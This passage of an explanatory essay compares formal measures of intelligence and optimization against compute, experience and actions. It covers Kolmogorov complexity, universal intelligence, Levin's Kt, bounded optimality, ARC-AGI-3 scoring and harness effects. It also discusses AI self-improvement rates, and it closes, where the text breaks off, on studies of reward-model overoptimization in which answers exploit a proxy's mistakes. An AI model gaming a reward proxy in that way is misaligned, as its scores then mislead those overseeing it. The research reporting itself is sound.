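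The length of each round also matters. The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a $k$ of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same $k$ from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve much more slowly than one that could rewrite its own software, even if $k$ were the same for both.

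Yudkowsky sets out three positions on the size of $k$. The most pessimistic is that $w$ units of work bring only $\log(w)$ units of improvement, because most search spaces are exponentially large. A million units of work would bring 13.8 units of improvement (using natural logarithms). Adding those to the original million and starting again still brings 13.8, so the process fizzles out at once. A middle position, which he attributes to Hanson, is that $k$ is slightly above 1. On this view, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially by reinvesting what it produces, and AI would gradually speed this up.

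According to the third position, $k$ is well above 1. Our ancestors' brains improved greatly without each step requiring exponentially more evolution, and humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky defends this position at length, although he calls this short version of the evolutionary argument incredibly oversimplified.

The pessimistic calculation has the same problem with scales as the ratio. Adding $\log(w)$ to $w$ assumes that a unit of improvement is worth one unit of work, but how much work an improvement is worth is the question in dispute. Random sampling always has logarithmic returns when measured in bits, because bits are a logarithmic measure. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power brings steady gains in a chess program's rating, but equal gains in rating mean equal changes in the odds of winning,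 not equal amounts of useful work. To find $k$, we would need to know how much more research an improved system can do, and neither bits nor chess ratings measure that.

Later work on the question is closer to what Hanson had in mind. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of hardware. *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor in AI research* examines how well labor can replace compute in that research, using data on how AI firms divided their resources between research compute and human labor from 2014 to 2024. If labor is a good substitute, a large supply of AI systems doing research could keep progress going without more hardware. Otherwise, the shortage of compute would hold them back. Experts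 still disagree about whether a software intelligence explosion is likely, which *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

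## How do formal definitions of intelligence count running time and task complexity?

A formal definition of intelligence has to specify which tasks to include and how much each should count, which Yudkowsky's ratio of power to resources doesn't do. The best-known definition includes every task a computer could simulate, gives the most weight to the simplest, and ignores how much computation the agent uses. Later definitions count running time, computational effort or experience, and can rank the same agents differently.

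### The length of the shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a string $x$ and a general-purpose computer $U$,

$$K(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p) = x} |p|$$

where $|p|$ is the number of bits in program $p$. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results.

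$K$ does not depend on how long the shortest program runs. No program can calculate $K$ for every string. To be sure of having found the shortest program, we would need to know what all the shorter ones print, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. As Hutter (2007) explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, we can only approach $K$ from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs.

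The choice of computer matters little for long strings. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a suitable program, so changing computers changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on the string.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter use $K$ to weight tasks in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat a task as an *environment* that takes turns with the agent. In each cycle the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards may never total more than 1. If $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, the agent's universal intelligence is

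$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ contains every computable environment that respects the limit on rewards.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit environment weighs about a million times as much as a 30-bit one, so an extra millionth of the reward in the first adds about as much to an agent's score as all of the reward in the second. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives those four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$, followed by 58.

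Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment, chess, but can't exploit even trivial patterns in simpler ones. It ranks below a basic program that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation.

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, but they weight environments by the complexity of the environment itself, because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes both the heavy weight on the simplest problems and the lack of a measure of difficulty. Of the two combination locks, the one whose dials click at the right digits probably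 takes a few more bits to describe, so Legg and Hutter's measure would give it slightly less weight, even though the silent lock takes about 15,000 times as many tries to open.

### Why computation is free

In this definition, an agent is a function that takes the history of the interaction and gives the probability of each next action. The function doesn't include how long the agent takes to choose an action, and the environment waits until it does. Two machines that choose the same actions therefore have the same universal intelligence, even if one takes a second per action and the other takes a century. AIXI has the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it relies on $K$.

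Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to mention limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They think that if the limits are unavoidable, the definition doesn't need to add them. If somebody overcomes the limits by discovering a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines are intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

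The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Real limits on computing speed would make the addition unnecessary if they affected the score, but they can't affect it when the environment always waits for the agent to act. Someone who wants slow machines to score lower has to include time in the test. Legg and Hutter consider efficiency important in its own right, and call achieving the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research.

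Universal intelligence takes into account how many tries an agent needs, but not how long it computes between them. For example, if the reward for opening a lock shrinks with every try, an agent that needs more tries earns less, but thinking for a year before the first try doesn't reduce its reward.

### Choosing the computer

Changing the computer changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but an environment's weight is $2^{-K}$, so a ten-bit change in $K$ changes the weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter recognized that this could alter the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the computer was simple.

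Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be. For any agent whose first action is certain, there is an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent starts with that action and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. One can build a computer on which the program for this environment is so short that it has 99.9% of the total weight. Programs for all other environments become about ten bits longer. On that computer, the chosen agent scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

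Even AIXI can score poorly if its own calculations use a different computer from the one used to score it. Any computable behavior, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scoring computer is chosen to favor it.

These computers are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. Requiring the computer to be easy to simulate on a standard machine only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats universal intelligence as one member of a family of measures, each of which weights the environments differently. That seems right, because somebody has to choose the weights, and Occam's razor narrows the choice but doesn't determine it.

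Since $K$ isn't computable, an agent's exact universal intelligence isn't either. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs, using each one as an environment, and averaging the agent's results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops an approximation for real agents.

### Levin's Kt and universal search

Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

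$$Kt(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p) = x} \big(|p| + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(p)\big)$$

A 20-bit program that runs for $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion, scores $20 + 30 = 50$. A 40-bit program that runs for $2^{10}$ steps, or 1,024, also scores $40 + 10 = 50$. If both print the same string and no other program that prints it scores lower, the string's $Kt$ is 50. Its ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, is at most 20, because $K$ does not count running time.

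The rule that one extra bit of program length counts the same as one doubling of running time comes from a method called *universal search*. If we have two programs that might solve a problem and don't know which is faster, we can run them side by side at half speed, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Universal search does this with all possible programs. It can't give infinitely many programs equal shares of the time, so it gives a program of length $l$ bits a share of $2^{-l}$. The 20-bit program needs about a billion ($2^{30}$) steps and gets about a millionth of the time, so it finishes after a total of $2^{20} \times 2^{30} = 2^{50}$ steps. The 40-bit program needs only 1,024 ($2^{10}$) steps but gets about a trillionth of the time, so it also finishes after $2^{50}$ steps.

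Unlike $K$, $Kt$ is computable. A program that contains $x$ and prints it gives an upper limit on $Kt(x)$. Only finitely many programs are short enough to beat that limit, and each must do so within a limited number of steps, so we can find $Kt(x)$ by running them all for that long.

$Kt$ gives about the same score to a program that searches for an answer as to one that already contains it. Suppose a six-digit lock has the code 483920 and gives no hints about how close a guess is. A program that contains the code needs about 20 bits to store it and finishes almost immediately. A program that counts up from 000000 until the lock opens doesn't store the code, but it makes 483,921 tries, which add about 19 to its score because $Kt$ counts the base-2 logarithm of running time.

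This helps separate the two puzzles that bits of optimization couldn't. A short program can subtract 1,000-bit numbers in about 1,000 steps, which adds only about 10 bits to its length. For a formula with 1,000 variables and one correct assignment, a short program can try every assignment, but its running time can add about 1,000 bits. Storing the assignment instead also takes about 1,000 bits. The formula therefore scores far higher than the subtraction, unless it has structure that a faster program can exploit.

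Universal search is far too slow to use in practice. If the best program for a problem is 1,000 bits long, the search takes about $2^{1000}$ times as long as running that program directly. It also has to check each program's output, so answers must be quick to verify. Hutter describes a later algorithm that removes the multiplying factor and the need for verification but adds an even larger fixed delay.

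$Kt$ depends more on the type of computer than $K$ does. Switching machines changes $Kt$ by at most a constant only if the two machines can simulate each other with a constant-factor slowdown. When a one-tape Turing machine simulates one with several tapes, $T$ steps may become about $T^2$, which doubles the logarithm of the running time. The 20-bit program would then score 80 instead of 50.

### A test with a clock

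Legg and Hutter suggest replacing $K$ with $Kt$ to turn their definition into a workable test. This makes the weights computable, but $Kt$ would count the running time of the program that simulates the environment. An environment that takes a long time to compute would weigh less, while the agent's own computing time would still have no limit.

José Hernández-Orallo had already used $Kt$ to grade the questions in an intelligence test, the C-Test. One question, with a complexity of 9, is which letter follows a, d, g, j. Another, with a complexity of 14, is which letter follows c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d. (The answers are m and d.) Legg and Hutter report that people who took the test got reasonable results, but they object that test-takers only make predictions and can't act.

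Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an interactive test that also limits the agent's time. They grade environments with a variant of $Kt$. The test starts with simple environments and very short time limits, then lengthens the limits as it runs. The next environment is more complex if the agent does well and simpler if it does badly. They called it an *anytime test* because an examiner can stop it at any point and get an estimate of the agent's intelligence, which becomes more accurate the longer the test has run. Because the test moves to harder tasks as soon as the agent can handle them, the simplest environments don't dominate the result as they do in universal intelligence.

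The clock measures elapsed time, not total work, so it counts the same time for an agent that uses 1,000 processors for one second as for one that uses a single processor for one second. Running the same program on a faster machine can therefore raise its score. This is sensible if the test is meant to rate the whole system, but not if it's meant to compare programs.

### Dividing by computational effort

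Ben Goertzel's 2010 definition, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, charges for computation directly. It starts from a probability distribution $\nu$ over environments and another, $\gamma$, over the goals an agent might have in each. Goertzel chose these to represent the situations and goals that matter in practice, where Legg and Hutter used all computable environments. If the agent always uses the same computational effort $Q$ for a given goal, the definition reduces to

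$$\sum_{\mu,\,g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\frac{V_{\mu,g}}{Q_{\mu,g}}$$

where $V_{\mu,g}$ is how well the agent achieves goal $g$ in environment $\mu$.

Dividing separately for each goal causes a problem that Yudkowsky's single ratio doesn't have. Suppose an agent has two equally likely goals and fully achieves the easy one with 10 operations and the hard one with a million. The easy goal contributes 0.05 to its score and the hard one 0.0000005. An agent that ignored the hard goal would score almost the same, and would score higher if it achieved the easy goal with nine operations. Goertzel also defined a version without the division, and the two numbers together are more informative than the ratio alone. Both are computable if the distributions cover a finite set of tasks with time limits, though someone still has to choose the tasks.

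### Comparison with random programs

Vanessa Kosoy's definition of *goal-directed intelligence* is closer to Yudkowsky's bits. In the version without limits on computation, one can ask how likely a random program would be to do at least as well as the agent:

$$g(\pi) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,E_{\pi'}[u] \geq E_{\pi}[u]\,\big] - K(u)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the policy of a program made of random bits, and $E_\pi[u]$ is the expected utility of the agent's policy. The first term is essentially Yudkowsky's measure, with random programs as the baseline and with the utility function and beliefs about the environment held fixed. The random programs are drawn from the *universal prior*, under which each extra bit of length halves a program's probability.

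The second term corrects for how complicated the agent's goal is. Suppose two agents use the same 300-bit planning routine, but one has a goal that takes 10 bits to describe and the other has a goal that takes 1,000. If no shorter programs do as well, their uncorrected scores are about 310 and 1,300 bits, although they plan equally well. Subtracting the length of each goal's description leaves about 300 bits for both.

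This version counts only what affects expected utility, so computation lowers a program's score only if it delays or prevents good results. This also caps the scores. A program that evaluates every possible plan and picks the best one can be quite short, and no agent can outperform it. An ingenious program that finds the same plan in a second therefore can't score higher than the exhaustive one. If the random programs also had to finish in a second, exhaustive search would be excluded from the comparison, and the ingenious program could score much higher. Kosoy's wider definition allows for limited computation, whereas the unlimited version isn't computable, because it uses $K$.

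### Experience instead of computation

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, the core of the definition is

$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

and the full version averages this over many tasks and ways of training. Prior knowledge is how much of a solution the system contained before it started, and experience is how much relevant information it received during training. The difficulty of generalizing is how much of the solution the training examples leave out.

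Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and each starts with a tenth of the information in the solution. One needs another tenth from experience, and the other needs seven tenths. Chollet's formula adds these amounts in the denominator, giving 0.2 and 0.8, so the first system scores four times as high. Its score would be the same if it used a million times as much computation to get more out of each example. Chollet measures information with Kolmogorov complexity, so the exact score isn't computable.

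The table compares the definitions.

| Definition | Resource it counts | Resource it ignores | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | cycles of interaction, if delay lowers the reward | the agent's computation | no |
| Anytime test | elapsed time | total work, number of processors | yes, as an estimate |
| Efficient pragmatic general intelligence | computational effort on each goal | anything left out of that effort, such as training | yes, for a finite set of tasks with time limits |
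| Goal-directed intelligence, unlimited version | none directly | computation | no |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | prior knowledge and experience | computation | no |

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark can't use quantities that nobody can compute, so it needs a substitute. For the video-game-like puzzles in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, counts the actions an AI system takes. The system sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation acknowledges that one might count data, time, computation and risk as resources, and uses actions to stand in for all of them.

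Suppose the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions, roughly the median among the people who completed it, and the AI takes $a$. The AI's score for the level is $(h/a)^2$. A system that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation squares the ratio because it thought that 50% would be too generous for taking twice as many actions. It caps the efficiency at 1.15 times the human baseline, so that finding a loophole in one level can't make up for doing badly elsewhere. (The printed formula squares the cap as well, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.)

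In a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice, and so on up to five times. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25 + 0}{15} \approx 47\%$$

The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or about 67%.

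To save money, the foundation stops an AI that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the score, since finishing after that point would earn less than 4% for the level.

Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions. An AI that tries moves blindly loses points, while one that simulates a billion moves internally before making the right one loses none. Like universal intelligence, the score counts interaction with the environment but not computation. It also doesn't measure prior knowledge. The foundation tries to limit the influence of prior knowledge by keeping the test games private and avoiding words, numbers and familiar objects.

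### One model, two harnesses

A language model can't play these games without a *harness*, the software that passes it each new screen and sends its actions back. The foundation originally wanted official scores without any purpose-built harness, because it thought a truly general AI wouldn't need one. It had found that a harness could raise Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but leave it at 0% on another. That model had the best official score, 0.5%, when the benchmark was released in March 2026.

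The software mattered even when it contained no strategies for the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to not enabling two settings. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available from one turn to the next, and the other condenses long conversations so that the model can continue them.

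ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses when OpenAI began releasing the model in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and condensing conversations. Those two runs used different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, which produced the 62.7%, the model scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so changing only the harness raised the score by about 36 points.

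TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its own published comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%, so the newer model, Astra, led by about 55 points, not 92.

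Each result measures the model and its harness together. In Legg and Hutter's terms, an agent is whatever turns the history of the game into the next action, so the same model in two harnesses makes two agents. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same minimal support. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize now reports both results.

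The adapter also reduced spending. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that it solved in both harnesses. The run that scored 99.9% still cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed. The action score can't reflect tokens, time or money, so ARC Prize reports the cost separately.

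At the maximum reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had equated action efficiency with learning efficiency, which is valid only if the players start with similar knowledge. A player who has seen many similar puzzles needs fewer actions to work out the rules of a new one. The foundation had already found signs that a model was familiar with its earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Astra's low action count shows that it needed little experience inside these games, but applying Chollet's definition would also require knowing how much of the solution it had before it started playing.

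## How should an agent with limited compute be judged?

An agent may choose badly because its program is poor, or because no program could have found a better choice on the same machine in time. Only the first is a fault in the agent's design. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard called *bounded optimality* that separates the two cases. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on its machine, on average over the situations it faces.

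Older standards apply to single actions. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, as if working this out took no time. A chess program could find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but Russell and Subramanian remark that this search might take $10^{50}$ times too long, so the program would lose on the clock. I. J. Good suggested taking the time spent deliberating into account and choosing the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. But finding this combination can take more computation than making the decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by optimizing the program, which a designer chooses once for all the decisions it will make.

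### The best program for a machine

Let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility when program $l$ runs on machine $M$ in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, each with a known probability. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ contains every program the machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

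The best program depends on the set of environments. For a single lock with a known code, the best program enters the code. For silent locks with random codes, no program can beat trying one new code after another at full speed. An agent that does this is bounded-optimal even if it has only ten minutes and nearly always fails.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the standard with three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and earns an average reward of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. When time runs out, the agent follows the best rule it has finished. With a deadline of 6 seconds, it should run the 5-second rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second rule finishes only 30% of the time and averages 0.21, while the 5-second rule averages 0.25. No other program made from these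 rules does better.

On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second rule becomes the better choice. It now finishes in 3.5 seconds and averages 0.455, while the 5-second rule finishes in 2.5 seconds and averages 0.375. Both rules take as many operations as before, and the 7-second rule still takes 40% more than the 5-second rule. Someone who upgraded the machine but kept the old program would miss much of the benefit.

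A better program can also improve an agent's performance on the same hardware. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation of a mail-sorting machine, the best sequence of rules did about 7% better than the best single rule when about six letters arrived per minute.

Bounded optimality assumes a fixed compute budget, so it doesn't compare agents on different machines. It also gives credit for unused compute only if the utility function includes it. If only the answer and the deadline matter, a program that finishes in a second is no better than one that gives the same answer just in time.

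### How far speed can make up for design

Proving that a program is the very best for its machine is rarely possible, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program $l$ is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival $l'$ and every complexity $n$ above $n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster, and $V^*$ is a program's worst result across all environments of complexity $n$. The program needs only a machine faster by some fixed factor to match any rival.

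That factor has to work for tasks of every size above $n_0$. On the clicking six-dial lock, an agent that ignores the clicks would need a machine about 15,000 times faster to make up for it. With twelve dials, the machine would have to be about 7.6 billion times faster, and each extra dial raises the figure again, so no fixed factor is enough and the agent fails the test. An agent that uses the clicks but checks every setting three times passes with $k = 3$.

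A machine's speed and a program's design are interchangeable when the worse program is slower by a constant factor. If the slowdown grows with the size of the task, a machine fast enough to make up for a bad program on one task will be too slow for a larger one.

The standard puts no limit on $k$. If a problem has an optimal program 1,000 bits long and its answers are easy to check, universal search meets the standard with a $k$ of about $2^{1000}$. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless $k$ were enormous". No program for the functions in Blum's speedup theorem meets the standard, because for every program there is another that is faster by more than any constant.

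The definition uses a faster machine instead of giving the program more time. The two are equivalent for an ordinary calculation, but extra time doesn't help a mail-sorting program once the next letter has arrived.

Russell and Subramanian also show that an agent can do well without knowing how much time it has. Their *universal program* runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds and so on. With the three rules above and a machine four times as fast, its answer at every moment is at least as good as the one the program designed for the uncertain deadline would give on the original machine. On the faster machine, the universal program averages 0.55 and the best program averages 0.58.

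### When to stop thinking

An agent also has to decide whether to think more about a particular decision. *Metareasoning*, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, treats each further computation as an action. In its simplest form, the *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states that the agent should stop computing and act when no computation has a positive value.

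Suppose a delivery company's computer generates one plan a minute. Each plan is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100, and every minute of delay costs $2. The company can go back to an earlier plan. If the best plan so far is worth $b$ dollars, the next one beats it with probability $(100-b)/100$, and by $(100-b)/2$ on average when it does. The expected gain from another minute is

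$$\frac{(100-b)^2}{200}$$

If the best plan so far is worth $60, another minute of computing adds $8 on average, so it is worth the $2 cost of the delay. At $80, it adds only $2, which just covers that cost. The computer should therefore stop at the first plan worth $80 or more. This takes five plans on average, and the chosen plan is worth $90 on average, or $80 after subtracting the cost of delay. If the computer always generated five plans, the best would be worth $83.33 on average before that cost. Checking the results before deciding whether to continue therefore gains $6.67 for the same average amount of computing.

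The $80 threshold doesn't depend on how many more plans the computer has time for. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that Hammar and colleagues found a threshold with the same property for AI systems that revise their own output.

With a computer four times as fast, each plan costs 50 cents in delay. The threshold rises to $90, and the computer generates ten plans on average before it stops. It does twice as much computation as the slower one in half the time, and ends with a better plan. The extra speed makes it worth holding out for a better plan, but finding one worth at least $80 would still take five tries on average.

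Considering only the next computation is enough here, but it can fail badly in other cases. The planner with the 40 switches spent its first 1,000 tests calibrating its instruments, and none of those tests improved its result. An agent that looked only one test ahead would have given up immediately. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this problem by assuming that the agent continues optimally after each computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the optimal continuation is usually intractable. Even so, short-sighted rules have outperformed planning methods that do no metareasoning.

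*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured the gains from extra thinking in language models. For one model, R1-32B, the first tokens of reasoning improved performance by 3.2% per 500 tokens, but reasoning beyond 12,000 tokens lowered it. Performance on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while the hardest problems benefited from up to about 8,000. The experimenters made the model continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early, so some of the decline may come from the interruption.

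Deciding when to stop requires judging how much gain would justify more computation, as well as measuring the gain. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that a person and a model could expect the same gain in accuracy from another step and still value it differently. If training rewards features of long answers even when the answers are wrong, a model may keep going after further steps add little accuracy.

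### Charging for information

Another approach describes all of an agent's limits with a single number. In Ortega and Braun (2012), *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, the agent starts from a default policy $p_0$, the probabilities with which it would choose each option without thinking. It moves to a new policy $p$ that maximizes

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

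The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the default, the same quantity that Garrabrant used to measure how far an action disturbs the baseline. With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*, which equals 1.44 bits. The number $1/\beta$ is the price of one nat in units of utility, so a higher $\beta$ means cheaper information. The solution is

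$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

When $\beta$ is close to zero, the agent keeps to its default. As $\beta$ grows, the agent becomes certain to choose the best option. If all codes for the six-digit lock are equally likely by default, and utility is 1 for opening it and 0 for failing, the agent enters the right code with probability 2.2% when $\beta$ is 10, 50% when it is 13.8, and 99.8% when it is 20.

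Solving this equation would be harder for the agent than the original decision. Ortega and Braun therefore assume that the agent searches at random until its resources run out, and that the formula describes its behavior from the outside. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a suitable search, in which the agent draws options from its default policy and accepts each one with a probability that depends on its utility. On the lock, it always accepts the right code and accepts a wrong one with probability $e^{-\beta}$. If it can draw the same code more than once, it makes about 500,000 draws when $\beta$ is 13.8 and about 998,000 when $\beta$ is 20. For this kind of search, $\beta$ does reflect how much work the agent does.

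### What the divergence leaves out

An agent might open a silent six-dial lock by trying codes, open a clicking one by using the clicks, or be told the code. In each case, its policy moves from a million equally likely codes to a single code, a KL divergence of 19.9 bits. The divergence measures how far the choice moves from the default and doesn't count the operations used to find it.

*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) uses the divergence as a stand-in for any resource, on the grounds that every resource must increase with the amount of information processed. The locks are a counterexample, because the silent five-dial lock with two working codes requires less divergence than the clicking six-dial lock but far more tries.

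Ortega and Braun derive their formula from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on probabilities, it is higher for less probable results, and the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. But the first assumption makes the cost the same for a silent lock and one that clicks. Ortega and Braun leave the question of how this cost relates to an algorithm's running time and memory for future work.

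Measuring optimization relative to a default policy can also leave out the computation that produced that policy. If training has already given the default policy a 50% chance of entering the right code, becoming certain takes only one more bit of optimization, however much computation the training took.

The divergence has a more literal meaning in communication. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes it as the information that must pass through a channel to whatever carries out the action. A narrow channel therefore limits how large the divergence can be, even for an agent with plenty of computing power.

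Ortega and Braun also give a physical reason for measuring an agent's resource use in bits. If a box at temperature $T$ holds a single gas molecule, pushing the molecule into a fraction $p$ of the box takes work of at least $-kT \ln p$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Fixing one bit means pushing the molecule into half of the box, which takes at least $kT \ln 2$. This is *Landauer's limit*, the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit. At room temperature it is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so 19.9 bits come to about $6 \times 10^{-20}$ joules. Real computers use far more, and a computer that erased nothing could in principle go below the limit. The work needed to fix a bit also depends on the device. Ortega and Braun note that setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes one bit but takes more work than moving a molecule.

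*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) keeps information and computation separate. It measures the shortest extra input that would let an agent reach a required performance within a given work budget, including the work of choosing which computations to perform. With a budget of a million tries, an agent needs no extra input to open the silent six-dial lock. With 1,000 tries, it needs a hint of about 10 bits, such as the first three digits. Unlike a divergence of 19.9 bits, these figures show how much information can replace a given amount of search.

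### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

One case shows how divergence, optimization power and effort differ. Suppose an agent draws $N$ outcomes from the default and keeps the best. If we rank outcomes from 0 to 1, a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of $N$ has probability density $N v^{N-1}$ at rank $v$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 N v^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N v^{N-1}\right) dv = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

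For $N = 1{,}000$ this is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. The same choice has an average optimization power of 10.8 bits.

| Choice | KL divergence | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Best of 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 10.8 bits |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 18.5 bits | 20.8 bits |
| Worst of 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 0.001 bits |

Divergence gives no credit for leaving things to chance, which is an improvement on optimization power. But it takes no account of preferences, so the worst of 1,000 draws gets the same figure as the best. (When outcomes can tie, the formula gives only an upper limit, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves.)

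In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) examined whether divergence could measure the amount of optimization in language models. They used models from the GPT-3 series, which are now several generations old. Developers often improve a language model's answers with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Because asking people is expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its outputs. They optimized for high proxy scores in two ways. Best-of-N sampling kept the highest-scoring of $N$ answers, while reinforcement learning changed the language model step by step to produce higher-scoring answers.

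With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the answers increasingly exploited the proxy's mistakes. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold scores $R$ followed

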